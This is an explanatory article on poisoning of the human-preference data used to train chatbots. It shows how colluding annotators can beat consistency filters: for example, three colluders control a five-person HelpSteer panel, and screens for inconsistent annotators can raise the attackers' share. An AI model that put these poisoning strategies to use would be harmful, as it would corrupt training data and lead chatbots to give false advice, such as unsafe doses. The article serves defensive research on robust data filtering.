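# Can coordinated poisoners exploit filters that trust consistent preference data?

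## What are consistency filters, coordinated poison and honest corrections?

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text. Developers later train it to favor the answers people like better, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. An annotator is whoever supplies the label, whether a hired worker or a user account.

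Annotators tire, misread prompts and disagree with each other, so developers clean preference data before training on it. A consistency filter is any rule that keeps, weights or relabels preference data according to how well it agrees with other data. Coordinated poison consists of false preferences that attackers have made consistent with one another, so it may pass such a filter. The same filter may discard, downweight or relabel an honest correction, which is a sincere and correct judgment that disagrees with most of the data around it.

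In an invented example, a user asks how many tablets of a medicine an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A gives the correct limit, four. Answer B gives eight, in smoother and more confident prose. Nine of ten annotators prefer B, and the tenth, a pharmacist, prefers A.

### From a preference to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the best-known models. A smaller contract with a data vendor, worth around half a million dollars, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. For NVIDIA's public dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), two vendors recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second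 is much better). Ordinary users contribute too. According to OpenAI's post *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

A label only ranks two answers. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct.

To turn rankings into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a number and ties the numbers to the chance that a person picks one answer over the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

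P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

With a = 2 and b = 1, that is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%.

A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score for any prompt and answer. Developers train it by minimising the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all pairs. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without letting it drift too far from its starting point.

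Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model's own probability for an answer, relative to that of a frozen reference model, can serve as the score. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the label.

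That last property makes a lone dissenting label matter more than its count suggests. When the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the ten medicine labels alone, the gap settles at ln 9, about 2.2 points in favour of eight tablets, where the formula returns 90%. There, each of the nine majority labels pushes the gap wider with strength 0.1, and the pharmacist's label pushes back with strength 0.9, so the pushes cancel. Without the pharmacist's label, only short training, regularisation and the influence of other pairs limit the gap.

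### Three things called consistency

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines cleaning a preference dataset as removing or correcting its unreliable examples, including pairs labeled in favor of the worse answer. No filter can directly observe which label is right, so a consistency filter uses agreement as a stand-in for correctness. Developers use three different kinds of consistency filter.

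**Panel agreement** is agreement among several annotators who judge the same pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) averaged the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the scores are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. The rule removed 10% of tasks. Weighted Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.843, and then to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Part of that rise is automatic, because the rule selects the scores that are closest together and kappa measures how close they are.

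In the medicine case, there are nine scores of 2 for eight tablets and a −3 from the pharmacist. The three closest scores are all 2, so the pair enters training as a clear preference for the wrong dose, and the rule discards the pharmacist's score as an outlier.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a preference dataset labelled by a small group of PhD students, also removed 15% of samples because annotators reached no consensus. Other filters target annotators rather than individual pairs. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor removed annotations from workers it deemed untrusted or who consistently had low agreement with others. A pharmacist who receives mostly medical prompts and often corrects the majority on them would also have low agreement.

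High panel agreement is evidence that the instructions were clear, that the difference between the answers was visible and that few people were guessing. Low agreement is only weak evidence of bad work, because honest people often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.268 for MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues say HelpSteer3 also drops pairs with a wide spread of ratings because the task may be too subjective or annotators may have missed something important, in which case the dissenter may be the one who noticed it.

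**Self-consistency** is how well an annotator's answers to repeated or equivalent questions agree with each other. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose giving annotators some items twice and counting how often the two labels match. They propose this because, on three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reliably tell careful work from careless work. In their model, an annotator handles a fraction η of items with care and flips a coin on the rest. Even a careful annotator's second answer is a coin flip with some small probability δ. The expected match rate is then 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is careful 80% of the time matches on 86% of duplicates, compared with 50% for one who always flips a coin.

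So the test measures effort. Liu and colleagues say they do not assume bad intent, and an attacker who followed a fixed rule ("always prefer eight tablets") would match on every duplicate about this medicine and outscore most honest people.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, widen the idea to four tests: the same item at different times, the same content in different words, the same pair in a different order, and different items that involve the same value. The tests catch real failures, such as an annotator who rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But they cannot detect an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" in an unintended sense, or one who lies consistently.

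**Model agreement** is agreement of a label with the prediction of a reward model or of a language model acting as judge. Yeh and Li compare several versions:

- In the reward-gap method, developers train reward models on the very dataset they want to clean, and flag the 10% to 40% of pairs where the chosen answer leads the rejected one by least.
- In the voting method, six publicly available reward models each vote on whether a label is wrong, and either a majority or all six must say so.
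- In the judge method, a general language model (GPT-4o in their tests) scores both answers and flags any label that contradicts its scores.

For each method, developers can either remove a flagged pair or flip its label. A match shows that the label fits what the model has learned, which is useful to the extent that the model learned from something better than the data being inspected. In the reward-gap method it did not, so a reward model that learned from the ten medicine labels would rank the pharmacist's label among the first to remove or flip.

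All three kinds of agreement count as evidence of truth only when errors are independent. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time, independently. They all pick the right answer with probability 0.33 and all pick the wrong one with probability 0.0003, so a unanimous panel is right with odds of about a thousand to one. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that something misleads all five at once, the odds fall to about three to one. With ten annotators instead of five, a unanimous panel is about as likely to be wrong as right, because ten people who are each right 80% of the time seldom all agree when they judge independently.

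Shared causes of error are common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. Rafailov and colleagues mention misconceptions that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat. Models that act as judges also share biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Collusion is another shared cause of error, but it is deliberate.

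### The attacker

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, distinguish two goals. In a promotion attack, the attacker wants the trained reward model to score a target answer above its competitors. In a demotion attack, the attacker wants the target to score below them. Their example of a demotion target is the vaccine information a chatbot should give when someone asks about an infectious disease. Either attack can target one kind of answer and leave everything else alone, so overall accuracy barely changes. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than ten percentage points need not raise suspicion in a field where people disagree so much.

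Attackers differ in what they can change. In the model of Wu and colleagues, they can flip a limited number of labels but cannot rewrite the answers. They might open fake accounts, bribe hired annotators, enter through an outsourcing firm or put malware on users' devices, and the cost of each route limits how many labels they can flip. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who adds whole new pairs, including the answers, to a public preference dataset but cannot control how developers later use it. This attack is realistic because collecting preferences is expensive and many teams download them instead. One dataset in their study takes its 349,000 training pairs from votes on Reddit. Both teams report strong effects from small amounts of poison.

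The attacker's knowledge also matters. Wu and colleagues vary whether the attacker knows the model's architecture and how much of the dataset the attacker can see. For a consistency filter, the relevant knowledge is the filtering rule. An attacker who knows the defence and plans around it is called an adaptive attacker. This knowledge can be easy to get, since the HelpSteer papers print their rule in full.

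Coordinated poisoners can concentrate their false labels on a few topics, unlike the bad data that filter designers usually have in mind. Suppose 1,000 labels are spread evenly over 100 topics, and 50 of them are false. If the false labels come from random slips, each topic has an average of 0.5 false labels out of ten, and the correct ones easily outvote them. Annotators who are consistently wrong, each for their own reasons, do more damage, but their errors fall on different topics and point in different directions. Coordinated poisoners with the same 50 labels can place six on each of eight topics and hold a majority on all eight. Poison is then 5% of all labels but 60% of the labels on those topics. This local share is the one to compare with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can force a wrong result.

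Researchers have measured a similar effect in chatbots that retrieve documents before they answer. Some defences compare the retrieved documents with one another to weed out planted ones. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that attacks on two such defences succeeded 23% of the time when the chatbot retrieved one planted passage, 52% with two and 59% with three. These figures do not carry over to preference data, because documents are not annotators, but the defences rest on the same assumption that consistent data can be trusted.

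The table shows how each kind of annotator should look to each kind of filter. The entries follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

| Annotator | Panel agreement | Self-consistency | Model agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin-flipper | Low | About 50% | Low |
| Independent annotator with a fixed error | Low | High | Low |
| Coordinated poisoner | High where poisoners hold the majority | High | High if the model learned from their labels |
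| Pharmacist making an honest correction | Low | High | Low, unless the model already has the right dose |

The pharmacist's row is nearly the same as the row for the annotator with a fixed error. The poisoner's row matches the one an honest majority would produce on the topics under attack.

### Two histories behind the same ten labels

The nine votes for eight tablets and the one for four could have come about in two ways. In the first, eight is the correct limit, nine honest people read the question carefully, and the tenth annotator is a crank who believes that all medicine labels overstate the safe dose. In the second, four is correct, one person controls the nine accounts that voted for eight, and the tenth annotator is a pharmacist. The labels are identical in both cases, so a reward model trained on them is also the same. Duplicate questions do not help tell the cases apart, because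 all ten accounts repeat their answers in both.

A filter that uses only the labels must therefore treat the two cases alike, so any rule that keeps the pharmacist's labels also keeps the crank's. If both histories produce these labels equally often, the labels don't change the odds between them. A longer record may not help, since colluders can answer all other questions honestly and earn the same reputation as the honest nine. The cases can be distinguished with information from outside the labels, such as a reference work that gives the dose, proof of a pharmacist's licence, or signs that one person opened all nine accounts.

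In a third history, there is no attacker. Four is correct, and the nine are honest but misled by answer B's confident prose. The filter still deletes the pharmacist, so ruling out collusion doesn't solve the developer's problem.

A filter can thus make two kinds of error, which should be measured separately. Retention is the fraction of a given group of data or annotators that a filter keeps. Poison kept is retention among the coordinated poisoners' labels, and honest corrections lost is the fraction of honest corrections that the filter discards. Both should be close to zero. In the colluding history, the three-closest-scores rule keeps the false verdict and discards the only correction, yet the remaining scores agree perfectly. Neither figure means much alone, because a filter that keeps everything loses no corrections and one that deletes everything keeps no poison.

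## How many colluding annotators does it take to control a label?

Three colluders on a panel of five can always control the label under the rule that NVIDIA's researchers published for their HelpSteer preference datasets. Two are enough if one of the three honest annotators already leans toward the wrong answer. These counts are calculated from the published rule, since nobody appears to have tested such panels with colluders. The reasoning comes from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when part of the data is bad.

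### The breakdown point

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point for a method applied to ever larger samples. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled already having formulas for the effect of a little contamination and wanting to know how much contamination they remained usable for before the estimate diverged to infinity.

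A simpler version, the finite-sample breakdown point, counts data points. If an attacker can replace k of the n values in a sample with any values, the breakdown point is the smallest k/n at which the attacker can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, credit this version to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983.

Suppose five people write down how many tablets of a medicine an adult can take in a day, and their answers are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5.

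- **Mean.** The average is 4. If an attacker replaces the 5 with a million, the average jumps to about 200,000. One bad value is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/5, and in a sample of n values it is 1/n.
- **Trimmed mean.** This method sorts the values, cuts the same number from each end and averages the rest. With one cut from each end, a single million disappears and the answer is still 4. With two, one of them survives the cut and the answer is about 333,000. The breakdown point is 2/5, or (g + 1)/n for a method that cuts g values from each end.
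- **Median.** The middle value is still 4 when two of the five answers are a million. It becomes a million when three are, so the breakdown point is 3/5.

Some texts, including the MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) and the textbook chapter *Robust estimators*, count the largest share of bad values that an estimate withstands rather than the smallest share that breaks it. This puts the median of five at 2/5 instead of 3/5, a difference of one annotator, which matters on a panel of five.

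In large samples the median's breakdown point approaches one half. The MIT notes prove that no estimate can do better if it shifts with its data, so that adding 10 to every value adds 10 to the estimate. Suppose such an estimate stays between −M and M no matter how an attacker replaces half of the sample. If we add 3M to every original value, the estimate for the shifted sample must stay between 2M and 4M, however half of that sample is replaced. Now build a third sample from half of the original values and half of the shifted ones. It is the original sample with half its values replaced, so its estimate must be at most M. It is also the shifted sample with half its values replaced, so the same estimate must be at least 2M, which is a contradiction.

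The ten medicine labels with two possible histories had the same problem. Once there are as many bad data points as good ones, the sample alone cannot show which half is bad. A method can accept one half only by using an assumption from outside the data. For example, the MIT notes describe an estimator that reports the smallest absolute value in the sample. It stays bounded as long as one good value remains, but only because it relies on the assumption that small numbers are right.

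### How bad data hide each other

Many filters remove outliers and then average what is left. Hampel found that the breakdown point explained why several such rules performed unexpectedly badly.

Suppose ten annotators rate a pair on the HelpSteer scale, from −3 to 3, and a filter deletes any rating more than two standard deviations from the mean. If nine honest annotators give −2 and one attacker gives 3, the attacker's rating is 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, and the filter deletes it. If eight honest annotators give −2 and two attackers give 3, the attackers' ratings are only 1.90 standard deviations from the mean, and the filter keeps both. The second attacker's rating moves the mean closer to 3 and increases the standard deviation.

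Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes it as one outlier hiding the effect of another, and traces warnings about it to Hampel in 1974. Outlier tests from NIST, the US standards agency, can suffer from masking when an analyst tests for one outlier and the data contain two or more. On an unbounded scale, two bad values in ten would completely break the two-standard-deviation filter, while breaking the median would take five.

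*Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) describes the opposite error, swamping, in which outliers affect the technique so much that "regular observations" look like outliers. If nine colluders rate 2 and a pharmacist rates −3, the same filter deletes the pharmacist's rating, which is now 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates both errors with a fitted line, where bad cases pull the line toward themselves and leave good cases far from it.

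Clustering makes masking worse. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) ran outlier tests on 2,000 simulated samples for each of three situations. Dispersed outliers caused swamping but not masking, while tightly clustered outliers caused both. Those simulations used continuous measurements, but colluding annotators can all submit the same number, which makes them about as clustered as data can be.

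Robust measures of spread do not fully solve this on a rating scale, where many people give the same score. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, usually withstands almost half the data being bad. But Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of them equal to 1.3, where changing one more value to 1.3 makes six identical and drops the measure to zero. A filter that divided by it would then flag every rating that differed at all from the majority.

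### A label can reverse before an estimate breaks

An average of ratings between −3 and 3 cannot go to infinity, and the MIT notes point out that a bounded estimate trivially has a breakdown point of 1 under their definition. But colluding annotators can still shift the average enough within that range to make a chatbot recommend eight tablets.

Hampel's answer was that "different needs require different definitions". The original definition was already meant to cover correlations, which lie between −1 and 1, but the results for them are less tidy. Hampel reports that in 1978 a student, Yves-Laurent Grize, calculated the breakdown points of three rank correlations, which in one setting were 0.29, 0.25 and 0.21. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Stoye with observing that any claim about a quantity can have its own breakdown point. For preference data, the claim is "answer A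 is better", and it breaks down when the final label favours B.

Colluders can reverse a label with far fewer votes than the classic figures suggest. Suppose five honest annotators give −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1, so that the median is −1. If one colluder replaces an annotator who gave −1 and gives 2, the median becomes 1. One vote in five is enough to reverse the label here, even though the median of five has a breakdown point of 3/5.

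In a large crowd, the share of colluders needed to control a label depends on how divided the honest people are. If a share p of honest people pick the right answer and colluders make up a share c of the crowd, the right answer gets p(1 − c) of the votes. It loses its majority when c exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is 50% if all the honest people are right, 37.5% if 80% are, and about 17% if 60% are.

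For rankings, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, replace the single breakdown point with a breakdown function. It gives the smallest share of votes an attacker must change to move the consensus ranking by at least a chosen distance. They measure distance as the fraction of item pairs that swap order, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. Their main example of a consensus is the Kemeny ranking, the ranking that disagrees with voters on the fewest pairs on average.

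In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the votes flipped more than half of the pairs. How much an attacker must change depends on the honest votes. When voters were nearly indifferent among all rankings, a small change to the votes reversed the consensus, and when almost everyone submitted the same ranking, only a large attack moved it. When the votes were split between two rankings that differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair, a small attack could swap that pair, but changing the rest of the ranking took a larger one. Goibert and colleagues connect this to fake reviews, which can lift a product just above its close rivals with little effort.

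Their remedy is to allow ties, because a consensus that declares two close items equal gives the attacker less to gain from a small manipulation. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) applies the breakdown function to two other voting rules, Borda (which averages ranks) and Copeland (which counts head-to-head wins). It also mentions training from human feedback as a case where developers merge many people's preferences in one step and ignore the weaknesses of doing so.

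### The HelpSteer panel rule

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference first select the three closest scores for each pair of responses, then drop the pair if those three differ by more than 2. They round the average of the three to the nearest whole number and exclude pairs that round to 0 from training. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators give a score of 0 because they wanted to encourage them to choose between the responses.

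On a panel of five, averaging the three closest scores gives something close to the "shorth", the mean of the values in the narrowest interval that contains half the data (half of five, rounded up, is three). NIST's *Shortest Half Midmean* recommends the shorth where outliers fall mostly on one side, but warns that it has low efficiency, meaning that it makes poorer use of clean data than the median does. In *shorth*, a manual page for statistical software, Huber and Pedroso Bras say that its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, while an ordinary mean needs four times as much.

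The shorth works well when honest values form one dense cluster with strays around it, because the strays fall outside the narrowest interval wherever they are. But the method selects for closeness, which colluders can easily achieve. Honest people who agree on which answer is better may still give scores of −1, −2 and −3, while colluders can all give exactly the same score.

The disagreement check comes after the trimming, so it applies only to the three scores that agree best and is a weaker safeguard against this than it looks.

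### Three panels

The panels below are hypothetical, with results calculated from the published rule. In each panel, the first answer is correct, so honest annotators should give negative scores. The trimmed mean drops the highest and the lowest score.

| Honest scores | Colluders' scores | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median | HelpSteer rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3, −3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
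| −2, −1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67, rounded to 2 |
| −2, −2, −2 | 2, 2 | −0.4 | −0.67 | −2 | −2 |

In the first panel, two honest annotators give the first answer the strongest preference the scale allows. The three colluders' scores are identical, so the rule keeps them and discards both honest ones. The pair then passes the disagreement check and enters training as a clear preference for the wrong answer. The plain mean of all five scores would have been 0, which would have excluded the pair from training.

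The second panel has an honest majority. Two of its three honest annotators prefer the right answer, and the third slightly prefers the wrong one. The closest three scores are 1, 2 and 2, which come from the third annotator and the two colluders, so the rule gives the pair a confident false label. Without the colluders, the rule would have dropped the pair as too contentious, because the honest scores differ by 3.

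In the third panel, the honest annotators agree exactly. The rule keeps their scores and discards the colluders'.

The difference between the last two panels holds generally. The rule can favour an answer only if all three kept scores favour it. If one of the three is −1, the other two can be at most 1, so the average is at most 1/3 and the pair rounds to 0 and drops out. Two colluders therefore need at least one honest annotator to favour the same answer. If one does, two colluders who both score 2 always win. Their scores lie within one point of any positive score, while every other trio on the panel spans at least two. The final label is 2 whether the honest annotator gave 1, 2 or 3.

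Honest annotators often split over which answer is better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples that survived the disagreement check had an average score of zero. Annotators could not give a score of 0, so at least one must have preferred each answer. Two colluders joining three honest annotators who were split this way could have made the label favor either answer.

On a panel of five, then, the HelpSteer rule acts as a majority vote on the label's direction, except that it sometimes abstains. It is no easier to reverse than the median, and it can be harder to reverse than the mean. If three honest annotators score −1 and two colluders score 3, the plain mean is 0.6, which rounds to a false label, while the rule returns −1. Its weakness is that a three-to-two split between annotators who strongly disagree looks unanimous in the training data.

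Erasing the disagreement also affects how much the label counts. Wang and colleagues tested a reward-model loss that multiplies each pair's contribution by the strength of the preference, and it outperformed the two alternatives they tested. Under that loss, a pair that three colluders all score 3 counts as much as three slight preferences.

An obvious repair is to check disagreement before trimming, but that would remove all three panels above, including the third, where the honest annotators all agreed and were right. A single colluder could then delete almost any pair by scoring it at the opposite end of the scale from the other annotators. Wang and colleagues in effect already gave annotators this power in HelpSteer3-Preference, where one vote for "neither response is valid" removes the whole sample. In HelpSteer2-Preference, such a vote removed only itself. An attacker cannot plant a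 false label with a veto, but could use it to reduce the number of correct labels on a topic.

Both datasets used other checks besides the panel rule. For the original *HelpSteer2*, which the preference data extends, the vendor screened annotators and had people review every annotation at least twice. Reviewers might catch a false label on a medicine dose, but they would be less likely to notice that honest scores had been discarded, because the vendor and the researchers together excluded about half of all annotations.

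### The odds of getting three seats

Colluders can control a panel only if they get onto it. If the developer assigns annotators at random from a large pool, each of the five seats goes to a colluder with a probability equal to the colluders' share c of the pool. The chance that they hold at least three seats is

10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵.

The second column of the table gives this chance. The third gives the chance that at least three of the five votes are wrong, whether through collusion or honest mistakes, assuming that each honest annotator independently prefers the wrong answer 20% of the time. Both columns are calculated rather than measured.

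| Colluders' share of the pool | Colluders hold three or more seats | At least three of five votes are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 0.86% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 25.1% |

Random assignment is strong protection against a small group acting alone. At a 5% share, colluders would control about 47 of the 40,476 pairs in a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, and they could not choose which ones. But the third column shows that at the same share, the chance of a wrong majority rises by 3.5 percentage points, about thirty times the chance that colluders hold three seats. Most of this increase comes from panels where one or two colluders vote with honest annotators who were mistaken anyway.

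Larger panels do not help against colluders who act alone, because the rule always keeps three scores. Colluders with a 10% share fill every seat on a panel of three 0.1% of the time, but they get at least three seats on a panel of four 0.37% of the time and on a panel of five 0.86% of the time. On a panel of three, the rule also has nothing to trim, so its disagreement check applies to every score. Two colluders can then get a pair dropped, but they cannot reverse the one honest negative vote.

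In *HelpSteer2*, three annotators first rated each sample, and two more joined only if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators, so roughly one in five went to a panel of five. The extra opinions help settle honest disagreements, but a colluder who disagrees sharply with the first panel also brings in two more annotators, either of whom could be an ally.

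The pool of annotators qualified to judge a given task may be much smaller than the whole workforce. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators, but its programming tasks went to people with software experience and its multilingual tasks to fluent speakers. Polish made up 2.2% of the multilingual part, or about 180 pairs. Suppose that 20 people judged those pairs (the true number may differ) and that three of them were colluding. If the developer drew panels of five at random, all three would sit on the same panel for 0.9% of the pairs. If the panels were instead drawn from all 6,400 annotators, the chance of three colluders sitting together on a given pair would be about one in four billion.

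All these odds assume that colluders cannot choose what they judge, but on many platforms they partly can. Some platforms let workers pick from a list of open tasks, and users who rate a chatbot's answers choose the topic when they type the question. Even when work is assigned, annotators can often decline it. Wang and colleagues mention that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference skipped tasks they felt unable to rate well. Colluders could use the same option to wait for the topic they want.

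Suppose colluders are 5% of annotators, everyone completes the same number of judgments, each pair receives five judgments, and the target topic accounts for 10% of all judgments. If the colluders had to judge whatever they were assigned, they would hold a majority on 0.12% of the topic's pairs. If they judge only that topic, they supply half of its judgments, and when these are spread at random, they hold a majority on half of the pairs. If they can also choose individual pairs, they have enough judgments to place three colluders on 83% of them.

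## Does removing inconsistent annotators increase the attackers' share?

Removing inconsistent annotators increases the attackers' share whenever honest people fail the consistency test more often than attackers do. Colluders who follow a script rarely contradict themselves, while honest people often do, especially on questions they have never thought about. If colluders make up 10% of annotators and a screen removes half of the honest annotators but no colluders, the colluders' share rises to 18.2%. This figure is calculated, because nobody appears to have run such a screen against colluding preference annotators. There is still a serious case for screening, starting with how often honest answers change.

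### Why honest answers change

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of annotators' answers are not preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Many respondents had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and it carries no information about the person's values. Constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever stands out, carry some information about their values, but a change of wording can change them. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".

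An experiment suggests that annotators hold many of their preferences weakly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 never noticed.

Ghafouri and colleagues score each annotator on four tests. The temporal, framing and order scores are the fractions of items on which the annotator gives the same answer when the item is repeated, reworded or reordered, respectively. On a 100-point scale, two ratings within about 15 points count as the same. The cross-item score is the correlation between the annotator's ratings of items that involve the same value. A developer can average the four scores, or use the lowest so that one failure disqualifies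 the annotator.

Bad labels are worth catching early because they barely change accuracy, the usual check. When Wu flipped a random 10% of the labels in a public preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Flipping labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than flipping the same number on clear pairs, and people waver most on close pairs.

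### What the tests found in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their tests to two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

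A pair of similar prompts counted as inconsistent if the same annotator scored them at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is much higher than 19.9% because it comes from a robustness check on a far larger pool, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent.

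These counts overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, only 65 involved the same reply to the same prompt. The other 71 mostly compared different replies, which an annotator can score differently without being inconsistent. The larger pool probably contains many such comparisons, since up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. The count of 240 includes about 106 cases in which annotators sensibly rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. After the researchers accounted for the expected direction, 78 observations (11.6%) remained inconsistent.

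The researchers narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same annotator had rated the same reply from the same model twice, with scores 35 points apart on average. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, one annotator scored two prompts 100 and 0, though both asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Inattention is a poor explanation, because Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 annotators scored clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 6.6.

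To see what filtering would do, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, the inconsistency ratio. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only themes in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts. The ratio is then

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that annotator's ratings.

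A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The filter kept the more consistent half of annotators, those with the lower ratios. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called the prompt harmful if most rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11.

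Li and colleagues' headline figure is that filtering flips 18.6% of prompts, but 17 of 150 is 11.3%, and only the two counts combined give about 18.6%. Some flips would occur even with a random half of the annotators, especially since the study aimed to take 84% of its prompts from the middle of the harm range, where people disagree.

The consistent half also rated harm 13.19 points higher on average. The halves are equal in size, so dropping the inconsistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The filter therefore changes whose views count, and we can't tell from these numbers which half was right. The ratio also favors uniform ratings. Prompts on the same theme can range from mild to dangerous, but an annotator who rates them all 90 gets a lower ratio than one who tells them apart.

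### How a screen changes the attackers' share

Suppose colluders make up a share e of the annotators, and a screen keeps a fraction p of the colluders and a fraction q of the honest people. Out of every 100 annotators, 100pe colluders and 100q(1 − e) honest people remain, so the colluders' new share is

e′ = pe / (pe + q(1 − e)).

The screen multiplies the ratio of colluders to honest annotators by p/q, so the ratio stays the same if the screen keeps both groups at the same rate. Colluders make up half of the remaining pool when pe = q(1 − e), which happens at a starting share of e = q/(p + q).

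With p = 1 and q = 0.5, that threshold falls from one half to one third. A starting share of 10% nearly doubles to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 18.2%. On a randomly drawn panel of five, the chance that colluders hold the three seats they need rises about fivefold, from 0.86% to about 4.5%. A second screen that again removed half of the honest people at random would raise the share to 30.8%. This second increase would be smaller if the honest people who survived the first screen were more consistent than those it removed.

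A median split is harsher than this example because it removes half of the pool however good the annotators are. If 10 of 100 annotators are colluders and all of them land in the consistent half, only 40 honest annotators remain, and the colluders' share doubles to 20%. If colluders started as a quarter of the pool, they would end up as half of it. Ghafouri and colleagues used the split to compare groups and recommend calibrating a threshold used in practice to the task. They also found no gap in the ratios that would separate good annotators from bad ones, so any cutoff would divide annotators with similar ratios.

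The number of honest annotators a consistency screen removes depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of texts for similarity on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. People are less consistent when choosing between chatbot answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

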